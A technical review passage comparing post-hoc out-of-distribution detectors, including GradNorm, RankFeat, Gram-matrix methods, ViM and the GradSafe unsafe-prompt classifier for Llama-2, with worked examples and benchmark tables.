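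This may be because normal images tend to have larger activations but a smaller 1 − p, so the two factors in the formula partly cancel out. With the uniform target, both factors tend to be larger for normal images and reinforce each other.

GradNorm has the same weakness as the energy score when activations are extremely large. The impossible fruit's GradNorm score is 72, about 12 times the apple's.

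### GradNorm's results

The main test used a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95, with AUROC in brackets.

| OOD data | Softmax | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.69% (87.59%) | 64.91% (88.48%) | 50.03% (90.33%) |
| SUN | 79.98% (78.34%) | 65.33% (85.32%) | 46.48% (89.03%) |
| Places | 81.44% (76.76%) | 73.02% (81.37%) | 60.86% (84.82%) |
| Textures | 82.73% (74.45%) | 80.87% (75.79%) | 61.42% (81.07%) |
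| Average | 76.96% (79.29%) | 71.03% (82.74%) | 54.70% (86.31%) |

GradNorm was better on every dataset and needed no tuning on OOD examples. Neither of its two factors did as well alone, with an average FPR95 of 71.00% for the activation norm and 73.18% for the distance from uniform.

The temperature results fit the formula. At a very low temperature, the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class for nearly every image, so the distance from uniform becomes nearly constant and only the activation norm still varies. At T = 0.0625, the average AUROC was 74.74%, almost the same as the 74.65% for the activation norm alone. T = 1 gave the best average AUROC and FPR95.

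GradNorm worked less well on large networks. Making a 101-layer ResNet three times as wide raised the average FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks with very many weights have less distinctive gradients.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GradNorm had the best average FPR95 and AUROC of the five detectors tested, but it did worse than the energy score on scenes from Places365. For CIFAR-100, its AUROC on those scenes was 65.99%, compared with 72.98% for the energy score.

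GradNorm's results also vary greatly between networks trained on the same data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.66% on a 20-layer ResNet. Lee and colleagues measured 88.75% on a DenseNet and only 59.43% on an 18-layer ResNet. On a DenseNet trained on house numbers, their AUROCs for six OOD datasets were 37.66% to 42.45%, so GradNorm usually ranked the OOD images as more normal than the house numbers. The formula doesn't guarantee that normal inputs produce larger activations, and in some networks they may not.

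### Scores without gradients

Huang and colleagues derived the factorised formula and used it to argue that GradNorm works because it combines information from the activations and the output. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) were less favourable to gradients. The network computes both factors in a forward pass, so the gradient is only one way of combining them, and others might work better.

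The first experiments used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-10, with each of the other two datasets as OOD data. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairs for some of the scores.

| Score | Uses a gradient? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | no | 93.5% |
| Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) | no | 93.3% |
| ExGrad, last layer | yes | 92.5% |
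| GradNorm, last layer | yes | 90.6% |
| GradNorm, all layers | yes | 89.2% |

ExGrad is a gradient score that treats each class in turn as the label, computes the L1 norm of the gradient, and averages the norms, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For the last layer, it equals 2/T times the activation norm times Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

For both GradNorm and ExGrad, the output factor alone had a higher average than the gradient score that contains it. It beat GradNorm by 2.9 percentage points on average and did better on five of the six pairs. The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the OOD data, where GradNorm scored 99.5% and the output factor 94.8%.

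On ImageNet, by contrast, the activation norm helped. On Huang and colleagues' ImageNet test, Igoe and colleagues multiplied several output measures by the norm. They reversed the sign of the energy score so that a higher value of any measure indicates a more normal input.

| Output measure | AUROC alone | AUROC when multiplied by the activation norm |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.2% | 82.1% |
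| Distance from uniform | 81.6% | 86.4% (this is GradNorm) |
| Energy | 82.7% | 87.9% |

The product of the activation norm and the energy beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets without using a gradient. ExGrad, which had done well on the small datasets, averaged only 69.4%.

On the small datasets, multiplying by the activation norm lowered the average AUROC of all three measures in the table. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the network's output may be enough to detect OOD inputs on easy tasks, and that networks for harder tasks are more often confidently wrong about these inputs. Their results don't provide a single formula that works best everywhere, so an engineer without OOD examples would not necessarily know whether to include the norm.

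### From the sum of activations to a count

The L1 norm is one member of a family. The norm of order q is

‖h‖_q = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|^q)^(1/q).

Low-order norms give more weight to the number of neurons that respond, and high-order norms give more weight to the largest activations. The order-0 norm is defined separately, as the number of non-zero activations. If a layer's neurons replace negative values with zero, this is the number of active neurons at a threshold of zero.

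The table compares the activations from the earlier example with a layer in which one neuron produces the same total.

| Activations | Order 0 | Order 0.3 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | 49.9 | 4 | 2.4 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Order 1 can't distinguish the two layers. Order 0.3 gives a much higher value when several neurons respond, but unlike a count, it also depends on how strongly they respond.

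Igoe and colleagues tried all 48 combinations of 12 orders and four output measures on ImageNet. Order 0.3 times energy had an average AUROC of 91.7%, compared with 87.9% for order 1 times energy. They acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they chose the order using the test images. With 48 combinations, some of the improvement could be due to chance. The best order might also differ for other OOD data.

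The order-0 norm was among the 12, but they single out order 0.3 as the promising result, which suggests that a plain count of non-zero values did not do better. One possible reason is that global pooling makes a channel's average non-zero if any position in it is active, so the count is the same for a faint response as for a strong one.

The success of order 0.3 still suggests that the number of responding neurons is useful. Normal images apparently tend to activate more neurons in the penultimate layer. Similarly, Jin and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs to language models were associated with sparser outputs.

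### Gradients of deeper layers

Every entry of GradNorm's last-layer gradient is the product of one activation and one difference between probabilities, so the gradient adds no information to the activations and the output. This is also true for detectors that use the gradient's direction instead of its size. Gradients can still be a convenient way to combine the activations and the output.

The same argument doesn't directly cover earlier layers. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient for one input is still a product, but one factor is now a signal passed back through all the later layers. That signal depends on the later weights and on which later neurons are active, so a detector can't compute it from the layer's activations and the final output alone.

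Using gradients from earlier layers has mostly made detection worse. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 54.70% with gradients from the last layer, 65.07% from the last block, 73.52% from the first block and 69.35% from all layers. *GradOrth* (2023), which projects gradients onto directions typical of the training data, also reports slightly better results with the last layer than with all layers.

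Igoe and colleagues challenged Lee and AlRegib's explanation that large gradients indicate a need for new features. A network could fit one image to a new label without new features by changing its output for every image. They therefore designed BatchGrad, a score whose loss also includes one training image from each class, so that the network must fit the new label while still distinguishing those classes. If the explanation were correct, the gradients of all layers should work better than those of the last layer, but the average AUROC was 78.7% for all layers and 92.5% for the last layer.

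This average is less conclusive than it looks because most of the difference between the two versions comes from the CIFAR-10 network. There, the version with all layers had AUROCs of 50.5% and 50.2%, no better than chance. On the other four pairs, it differed from the last-layer version by at most 2.5 percentage points and was better on one.

Combining the gradients from all the layers into one number may also work poorly. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* finds that a few layers dominate the overall size of the gradient in deep generative models, which learn to produce data instead of classifying it. It also finds that separate sizes for each layer distinguish normal from OOD inputs better than the overall size does. If one layer's gradient is typically of size 1,000 and another's is of size 1, doubling the second would barely affect the total,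 even if it were a reliable sign of an OOD input.

Lee and colleagues keep the layers separate. *GIT* (2023) does too, and it computes the loss by comparing the network's output for a transformed image with its original prediction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found that gradient sizes separated the digits from OOD datasets throughout the layers, while their activation sizes overlapped. This suggests that deeper gradients contain information that activation sizes miss. However, they plotted class averages, which hide the variation between individual images, and a layer's activations contain much more information than their size.

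Igoe and colleagues' results refute the claim that last-layer gradients add information, but they don't show whether deeper gradients are useful when a detector treats each layer separately. A fair test would train two detectors on the same examples, one using each layer's gradients and the other using the full activations.

Some later methods use gradients to select data or features, rather than using the size of a gradient as the final score. *Medix* (2025) looks for the OOD inputs in an unlabelled mixture of normal and OOD inputs. It measures the distance between the average gradient of known normal inputs and a summary of the mixture's gradients. It then repeatedly removes the inputs whose absence reduces this distance the most, labels them OOD, and stops when the distance barely changes. Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the features that give OOD inputs falsely high confidence,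 and suppress those features before computing the output.

### GradSafe

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies weight gradients to language models. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's usual training loss for that reply. The idea is that training a safety-trained model to comply with different unsafe prompts would change certain weights in similar ways, while training it to comply with safe prompts would change them differently.

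The detector compares the directions of gradients using cosine similarity. Gradients can have negative entries, so the similarity can be as low as −1, when two gradients point in opposite directions. Multiplying a gradient by 10 doesn't change the similarity, but it would make the GradNorm score 10 times as high.

The set-up uses only two unsafe and two safe prompts. One safe prompt asks how to make a cake, and one unsafe prompt asks for fake news. GradSafe then selects its weights as follows:

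1. It computes the gradient for each of the four prompts and divides every weight matrix into its rows and columns. For the seven-billion-weight version of Llama-2, this gives 2,498,560 slices.
2. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to form a reference.
3. It computes how similar each of the four prompts is to that reference, then subtracts the average for the safe prompts from the average for the unsafe ones.
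4. It keeps the slices where this gap is greater than 1.

Suppose that the unsafe prompts have an average similarity of 0.9 in two slices, and the safe prompts average −0.4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The gaps are 1.3 and 0.4, so GradSafe keeps only the first slice, because it requires a gap greater than 1. Similarity can't exceed 1, so a gap that large means the safe prompts have a negative average. In the selected slices, the two groups of prompts would therefore tend to change the weights in opposing directions. GradSafe selects about 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns, roughly 200,000 slices in total.

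GradSafe compares a new prompt's gradients with the unsafe reference in each selected slice and averages the similarities. It flags the prompt as unsafe if the average is above 0.25. If there were only three slices, with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the average would be 0.3 and GradSafe would flag the prompt.

### GradSafe's results

Xie and colleagues used two test sets. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, some of them unsafe. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and is used to check whether a system mistakes safe prompts for unsafe ones. The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, which is 44.4% for XSTest.

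| Detector | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama Guard | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| GradSafe | 75.5% | 93.6% |

The first two are online services for detecting harmful content. Llama Guard is a version of Llama-2 trained on about 10,000 prompts and replies to recognise unsafe text. GradSafe did better than Llama Guard with only four labelled examples. GPT-4, which gave only yes-or-no answers in this test, had higher precision and recall than GradSafe on XSTest.

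At the chosen threshold, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest with a precision of 85.6%. That works out to 190 correct alarms, plus 32 false alarms on the 250 safe prompts, a false alarm rate of 12.8%. Ordinary prompts might cause fewer false alarms than those in XSTest, but this rate would be far too high where unsafe prompts are rare.

Selecting the weights helped. When Xie and colleagues compared the whole gradient instead, AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 75.5% to 63.3%. A version that trains a simple classifier on the similarities reached 81.6%. With 20% of the ToxicChat training data, this version did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

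The choice of unsafe reference prompts also made some difference. With two chosen at random from a pool of ten, AUPRC on XSTest averaged 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Using all ten gave 93.2%. Changing the safe reference prompts had almost no effect.

Two other experiments support the idea that GradSafe depends on the model's safety training. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered AUPRC on XSTest only from 93.6% to 91.4%, but the neutral word "I" lowered it to 68.7%. On a version of Llama-2 without safety training, AUPRC was 57.4%, not far above chance. GradSafe is therefore unlikely to work on models that haven't learned to refuse unsafe requests, and its performance may vary among those that have.

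Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, although many unsafe prompts are direct requests with no attempt to get around a restriction. Their results may therefore be little evidence of how well GradSafe detects elaborate attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with AbnorDetector, GradSafe missed every prompt from one attack collection.

Igoe and colleagues' algebra does not apply to GradSafe, which uses weights from many parts of the model. But Xie and colleagues did not compare GradSafe with a detector that uses the same model's activations and the same four reference prompts, so it is unclear whether the gradients are necessary. Using gradients also means that GradSafe needs a backward pass for every prompt and can't run on a model whose weights are private.

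## Singular values of one input's feature map

A detector can arrange the feature map, a convolutional layer's output for one image, as a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. For example, a feature map with 2,048 channels on a 15 by 15 grid becomes a matrix with 2,048 rows and 225 columns.

Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix X as a sum of simple parts:

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

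Each part has rank one, meaning it is a single mix of channels (u) whose strength (v) varies by position. The vectors u and v have length 1, so the singular value s measures the strength of the whole part, and s₁ is the largest. If s₁ is much larger than the others, roughly the same mix of channels responds across the whole image. If several singular values are similar, different regions activate different mixes. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared activations.

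### A larger top singular value

In *RankFeat*, Song, Sebe and Wang (2022) compared these values for normal and OOD images in a network trained on ImageNet. The OOD images tended to have a clearly larger top singular value, while their other singular values were about the same size as those of normal images. On average, the square of the top singular value made up 28.57% of the sum of all the squared singular values for ImageNet, and between 35.17% and 42.21% for the four OOD datasets. The texture images, which often look similar throughout, had the highest share.

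When they removed the top part, the predicted class changed for most OOD images but stayed the same for most normal ones. They concluded that this part may be largely responsible for overconfident predictions on OOD images.

GradNorm relies on normal images having larger activations in the same network. This finding and the observation above could both be right if OOD images activate fewer channels more strongly, because GradNorm adds up absolute values, while singular values depend on squares. For example, activations of (2, 2, 2, 2) have a larger sum than activations of (6, 0, 0, 0), 8 versus 6, but a smaller sum of squares, 16 versus 36.

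### Removing the top part by hand

RankFeat, the detector that Song and colleagues built on this observation, subtracts the top part from the feature map:

X′ = X − s₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

RankFeat then passes X′ through the rest of the network and computes log Σₖ exp(y′ₖ) from the new logits y′ₖ. This is the energy score with its sign reversed, so a higher score means a more normal input. RankFeat needs no training data because the direction it removes comes from the input itself.

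Suppose a feature map has two channels and two positions, with singular values of 5 and 1. If its top part, 5u₁v₁ᵀ, gives equal weight to both channels and both positions, then u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 1)/√2, and every entry of that part is 5 × ½ = 2.5.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Top part | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Remainder | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

If the rest of the network averages each channel and uses the averages as logits, both original logits are 2.5 and the score is 3.19. After the removal, both logits are 0 and the score is 0.69.

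A second map has activations of 3, 0 in one channel and 0, 2 in the other, so its singular values are 3 and 2. Its score is 1.97 before the removal and 1.31 after it. The first map therefore looks more normal than the second before the removal and less normal after it. If the first came from an OOD image and the second from a normal one, RankFeat would correct the ranking.

### Results on ImageNet

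The main test used a 101-layer ResNet and the same four OOD datasets as the GradNorm experiments. Song and colleagues compared RankFeat with softmax confidence, ODIN, energy, the Mahalanobis distance, GradNorm and ReAct. The table shows the two strongest of these, with FPR95 first and AUROC in brackets. The last column gives results for scores computed from the average of the two blocks' logits.

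| OOD data | GradNorm | ReAct | RankFeat, block 4 | RankFeat, block 3 | RankFeat, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 50.03% (90.33%) | 44.52% (91.81%) | 46.54% (81.49%) | 49.61% (91.42%) | 41.31% (91.91%) |
| SUN | 46.48% (89.03%) | 52.71% (90.16%) | 27.88% (92.18%) | 39.91% (92.01%) | 29.27% (94.07%) |
| Places | 60.86% (84.82%) | 62.66% (87.83%) | 38.26% (88.34%) | 51.82% (88.32%) | 39.34% (90.93%) |
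| Textures | 61.42% (81.07%) | 70.73% (76.85%) | 46.06% (89.33%) | 41.84% (91.44%) | 37.29% (91.70%) |
| Average | 54.70% (86.31%) | 57.66% (86.67%) | 39.69% (87.84%) | 45.80% (90.80%) | 36.80% (92.15%) |

RankFeat had the best averages by a wide margin. Its main weakness was block 4 on iNaturalist, where it had an AUROC of 81.49%, compared with 87.59% for plain softmax confidence.

RankFeat also had the best averages on two other ImageNet networks. On SqueezeNet, a very small convolutional network, its FPR95 was 51.94% using block 4, compared with 66.16% for GradNorm. On T2T-ViT-24, a Vision Transformer, its FPR95 was 51.58%, compared with 57.59% for ODIN. GradNorm did worse than chance on the Transformer, with an AUROC of 29.61%.

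### Layers, ranks and computing time

Later blocks gave much better results than early ones. The average FPR95 was 76.65% with block 1 alone and 73.23% with block 2, both worse than the 71.03% for the ordinary energy score. Song and colleagues attribute the poor results from early blocks to the simpler features in early layers.

They also varied how much of the block 4 feature map to remove.

| Change to the feature map | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
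|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary energy score) | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Remove the top part | 39.69% | 87.84% |
| Remove the top two parts | 57.92% | 87.51% |
| Remove the top three parts | 61.94% | 86.17% |
| Keep only the top part | 58.49% | 86.30% |

Removing a second part greatly increased FPR95 but hardly changed AUROC. The last row is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. If the top part mainly gave OOD images false confidence, a score based on that part alone should make them look too normal, but it separated them from normal images better than the full feature map did. The top part evidently also contains useful information about normal images, even though removing it gave the best FPR95.

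RankFeat needs only the top part of the decomposition, so computing all of it would waste time. Power iteration finds this part by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and then its transpose, rescaling it each time. In the symmetric two-by-two example, without rescaling, the vector (1, 0) becomes (3, 2), then (13, 12), then (63, 62). The vector quickly approaches the correct direction, where both entries are equal.

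The full decomposition took 18.01 milliseconds per image. Twenty rounds of power iteration took 9.22 milliseconds and raised the average FPR95 only from 39.69% to 39.75%. Five rounds were only 0.22 milliseconds faster, at 9.00, and raised it to 41.36%. ReAct took 8.79 milliseconds, and GradNorm, which processes images one at a time, took 80.01.

### The theory behind RankFeat

Song and colleagues derive an upper limit on the RankFeat score. For a feature map that the network averages over N positions and passes to a final layer with Q classes, a corrected version is

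score ≤ (1/√N) · (s₂ + s₃ + …) · w + b + log Q,

where w is the largest sum of absolute weights for any class and b is the largest absolute bias, a constant that the final layer adds to a logit. The published formula has 1/N instead of 1/√N, but the proof does not justify this. For example, a vector of length 1 over four positions can be (½, ½, ½, ½), which has an average of ½, not ¼ or less. The correction does not affect their main conclusion, which is that removing a larger s₁ lowers the limit by more.

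This conclusion falls well short of explaining the results. An upper limit does not determine the actual score. The limit after the removal also depends only on the remaining singular values, which Song and colleagues found to be similar for normal and OOD images, so the formula gives no reason to expect OOD images to score lower. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not strictly guarantee anything about the score.

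Their second argument comes from random matrix theory. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the distribution of eigenvalues for a large matrix built from purely random data. Song and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the eigenvalues of 1,000 normal and 1,000 OOD feature maps were from this distribution. In block 4, removing the top part reduced the divergence from 18.36 to 17.07 for normal images and from 18.24 to 15.79 for OOD images. They infer that what remains of an OOD feature map is less informative. This is their interpretation of the measurements, and both kinds of map remained far from random.

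They also do not prove that OOD images should have a larger top singular value, but they conjecture that a trained network represents familiar images with many different mixes of channels and unfamiliar ones with fewer. An experiment supports the idea that training is responsible, because the singular values were similar for normal and OOD images when the network had random weights, and the gap grew as training continued. The experiment covered only one network, so it does not show whether the gap will appear in others.

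### Tests on other networks

Later comparisons are much less favourable. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROC for near-OOD images, which resemble the normal data, and far-OOD images, which differ from it more clearly. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes.

| Normal data and network | Energy, near | Energy, far | RankFeat, near | RankFeat, far |
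|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.58% | 91.21% | 79.46% | 75.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.91% | 79.77% | 61.88% | 67.10% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 82.50% | 90.86% | 56.92% | 38.22% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.89% | 89.47% | 50.99% | 53.93% |

RankFeat was worse than the ordinary energy score in every test. On ImageNet it was close to chance, although Song and colleagues' main experiment used the same normal data. On ImageNet-200, it usually ranked far-OOD images as more normal than the normal images.

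Results on CIFAR-100 also conflict. Song and colleagues used a 56-layer ResNet they had pretrained on ImageNet. With textures as the OOD data, FPR95 was 30.89% for RankFeat and 88.47% for softmax confidence. *RankOOD* (2025), also using textures, reports 66.87% for RankFeat and 61.88% for softmax confidence. RankFeat's large advantage in the first test therefore came partly from an unusually poor softmax result. Pretraining might also have helped RankFeat, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell.

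*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compared three networks with the same T2T-ViT-14 design, each trained from scratch on ImageNet. RankFeat's performance varied greatly between them, while scores based on the logits were more stable. An engineer would therefore need to test RankFeat on the exact network in use, which requires suitable OOD examples.

These comparisons test how well RankFeat detects OOD images, but they don't test whether those images have a larger top singular value. They could have one in all these networks, and removing it could still fail to help, for example if normal images also depend heavily on the top part. Measuring the singular values in the networks where RankFeat fails would show whether the observation fails there too.

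### Gram matrices

An earlier detector uses more of the information in the feature map. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, measure which channels respond together in each layer. For a feature map F, the Gram matrix is

G = FFᵀ.

The Gram matrix's entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the products of their activations. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one channel's squared activations, which measures that channel's strength. In the two-channel example, each diagonal entry is 3² + 2² = 13, and the off-diagonal entry is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

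The eigenvalues of this matrix are 25 and 1, the squares of the singular values 5 and 1. This relationship holds for any feature map. Unlike the singular values, the Gram matrix also shows which channels are involved. A map with activations of 5, 0 in one channel and 0, 1 in the other has the same singular values as the example, but its Gram matrix has 25 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rearranging the positions changes neither the Gram matrix nor the singular values, so neither shows where in the image the channels respond.

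Sastry and Oore also use higher-order Gram matrices. For each order p from 1 to 10, they raise every activation to the power p, compute the Gram matrix, and take the p-th root of each entry. Higher orders give more weight to large activations. At order 10, the example's entries of 13 and 12 become about 9.0 and 6.4. Only the order-1 matrix has the squared singular values of F as its eigenvalues.

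The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class, it records the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
2. For a new image, it compares each entry with the range for the predicted class. An entry within the range contributes zero. An entry outside contributes its distance from the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit.
3. It adds up these deviations within each layer, divides the total by the layer's average on normal validation images, and sums over the layers.

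If the range is 10 to 14, an entry of 21 contributes (21 − 14)/14 = 0.5, and an entry of 8 contributes (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. To save time and storage, the main experiments used the sum of each row instead of the individual entries, which changed the results by less than half a percentage point.

Sastry and Oore tested the detector on 24 combinations of network, normal data and OOD data. By their count, it was best in 15, about equal to the best in six and second in the other three. It used no OOD examples, while its main competitors, ODIN and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, had settings tuned on them. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as the OOD data, the detector's FPR95 was 2.4%, compared with 12.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 49.5% for softmax confidence.

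The method did badly when the OOD images resembled the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the ResNet's FPR95 was 67.2% and its AUROC was 79.0%. With the two datasets reversed, its FPR95 rose to 87.9% and its AUROC fell to 67.8%.

The choice of layers may explain this, as it may explain NAC-UE's weak result on photographs of scenes. Early layers were much more informative than later ones, the opposite of RankFeat's results. Researchers often use Gram matrices to describe a picture's textures and style, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hardly differ in style.

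The ablations also raise doubts about how much pairs of channels matter. Excluding the tests of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 4.3% with all the entries, 4.6% with only the diagonal entries and 4.4% with only the off-diagonal ones. Knowing which channels respond together therefore added very little to knowing how strongly each one responds. Pairs helped more in a version that compared each entry with its mean and variance instead of its range, but that version was worse overall.

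### Singular values of the weights

A network's weight matrices also have singular values, which are the same for every input. A follow-up paper, *RankFeat&RankWeight* (Song, Wang and Sebe, 2023), removes the top part of the last large weight matrix before the final layer. This method, RankWeight, needs only one decomposition, which can be done in advance. Combining it with RankFeat lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet to 16.13%. The best result, 15.46%, came from combining RankWeight with the activation-pruning detector ASH, without removing the top part of each feature map.

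*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) builds on RankWeight but warns that removing the top part entirely may discard information the network needs to classify normal images. Its method combines several saved versions of a network and learns how much of each top part to keep.

SNoJoE (Spectral Normalized Joint Energy) also uses the singular values of weights, together with an energy score. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*, designed it for classifiers that can give one image several labels, such as "person" and "dog". Its score is

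Σₖ log(1 + exp(fₖ)),

where fₖ is the logit of label k and a higher score means more normal. With three labels, logits of 3, 2 and −4 give 3.05 + 2.13 + 0.02 = 5.20. If the second logit were also −4, the score would be 3.09, so several confident labels make an image look more normal than one does.

SNoJoE combines this existing joint energy score with spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrices of the first few layers by their largest singular values during training. It is not post hoc, because it changes training, and it does not compute the singular values of an input's feature map.

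After the division, a weight matrix can't increase the distance between two inputs. Mei and colleagues argue that the division also stops the network from mapping different inputs to almost the same features. Their formula applies to residual layers, which add a correction to their input. If the correction multiplies distances by at most α, the layer keeps at least 1 − α of the original distance. But dividing by the full singular value guarantees only that α is at most 1, and at α = 1 that minimum is zero. The formula therefore doesn't show that SNoJoE preserves distances.

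The experiments used a 101-layer ResNet trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 possible labels. One OOD dataset contained 20 other classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and the other contained textures. The table gives FPR95, with AUROC in brackets.

| Detector | ImageNet classes | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Joint energy, main comparison | 31.96% (92.32%) | 10.87% (96.78%) |
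| SNoJoE, no layers normalised | 31.37% (93.37%) | 6.21% (97.87%) |
| SNoJoE, seven layers | 48.19% (89.59%) | 6.72% (98.20%) |
| SNoJoE, eight layers | 30.85% (92.98%) | 4.91% (98.49%) |
| SNoJoE, nine layers | 28.49% (93.48%) | 5.02% (98.48%) |

Mei and colleagues report that SNoJoE reduces FPR95 on textures by 54% relative to joint energy. However, they got most of that improvement without normalising any layers, which suggests that it came from some other difference in training. Normalising nine layers lowered FPR95 on textures by a further 1.19 percentage points, but normalising seven made detection much worse on the ImageNet classes.

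## Principal components of the training data

RankFeat decomposes the feature map of one image at a time. Eigenvalues can also describe how a layer's activations vary across the whole training set. A detector can flag inputs whose activations combine in ways not seen in the training data.

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). It treats a layer's activations for one input as a feature vector and computes the covariance matrix of these vectors over the training set. Each diagonal entry is one neuron's variance, and every other entry measures how two neurons vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are independent directions of variation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, the training features lie near a space with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons.

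### A plane in three dimensions

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the training set has four inputs. After subtracting each neuron's average, the inputs' feature vectors are (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The last two coordinates are equal in each vector, so all four vectors lie in a plane.

The first coordinate has a variance of 2. The other two each have a variance of 0.5 and a covariance with each other of 0.5. The remaining covariances are zero. The matrix has these eigenvalues:

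- 2, along (1, 0, 0)
- 1, along (0, 1, 1)
- 0, along (0, 1, −1)

The directions with non-zero eigenvalues span the plane. To test a new vector, a detector splits it into a part within the plane and a remainder, called the residual.

| Test vector | Part in the plane | Length of residual | Share of length kept in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 58% |
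| (10, 5, 5) | (10, 5, 5) | 0 | 100% |

Every coordinate of (1, 1, −1) is within its range in the training data, so checking each neuron separately would find nothing unusual. PCA detects it because the last two coordinates have opposite signs. However, PCA misses (10, 5, 5), which is far from all the training data but still in the plane.

The two scores in the table also differ. Doubling (1, 1, −1) doubles its residual to 2.83 but leaves the share at 58%.

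### ViM's extra class

A classifier usually has more neurons in its penultimate layer than it has classes, so some changes in the activations have no effect on the logits. For example, in the fruit network's final layer, activations of (9, 4, 0) would produce logits of 9 and 4, the same logits as the apple's activations of (5, 0, 1). A detector that uses only the logits can't distinguish these two sets of activations. The residual can capture such differences, but it doesn't measure which class an input resembles.

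Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two kinds of information. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested classifiers of harmful prompts.) ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, works as follows:

1. It moves the origin of the feature space so that the logits no longer need a bias term, then finds the main directions of the training features around that origin. This differs slightly from ordinary PCA, which places the origin at the mean.
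2. It keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, 1,000 of them for layers with more than 1,500 neurons and 512 for smaller layers.
3. It multiplies the length of a new input's residual by a constant α to get an extra "virtual" logit. The constant is the average highest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length.
4. It applies the softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one. The probability of the virtual class is the score, and a high score means abnormal.

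For example, suppose the training images have an average highest logit of 10 and an average residual of 4, so α = 2.5. An input with logits of 8, 5 and 2 and a residual of 2 has a virtual logit of 5 and a score of 4.5%. If its residual were 4, the virtual logit would be 10 and the score 87.5%.

Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks inputs in the same order as

α · (length of residual) − log Σₖ exp(fₖ),

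which is the scaled residual plus the energy score. The table gives AUROC for these scores on a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is a varied collection of 17,632 photographs that people checked by hand, and ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool detectors.

| OOD data | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.77% | 80.58% | 91.54% |
| Textures | 81.09% | 97.66% | 98.92% |
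| iNaturalist | 84.47% | 76.76% | 89.30% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59% | 81.57% | 83.87% |

The residual did very well on textures but worse than energy on iNaturalist, while ViM beat both on every dataset. Two other detectors did better than ViM on iNaturalist, where the OOD images had the smallest average residual (4.65, compared with 8.16 for textures). ViM's improvement was much smaller on a pretrained Vision Transformer. On OpenImage-O, for instance, its AUROC was 97.61%, compared with 97.11% for energy.

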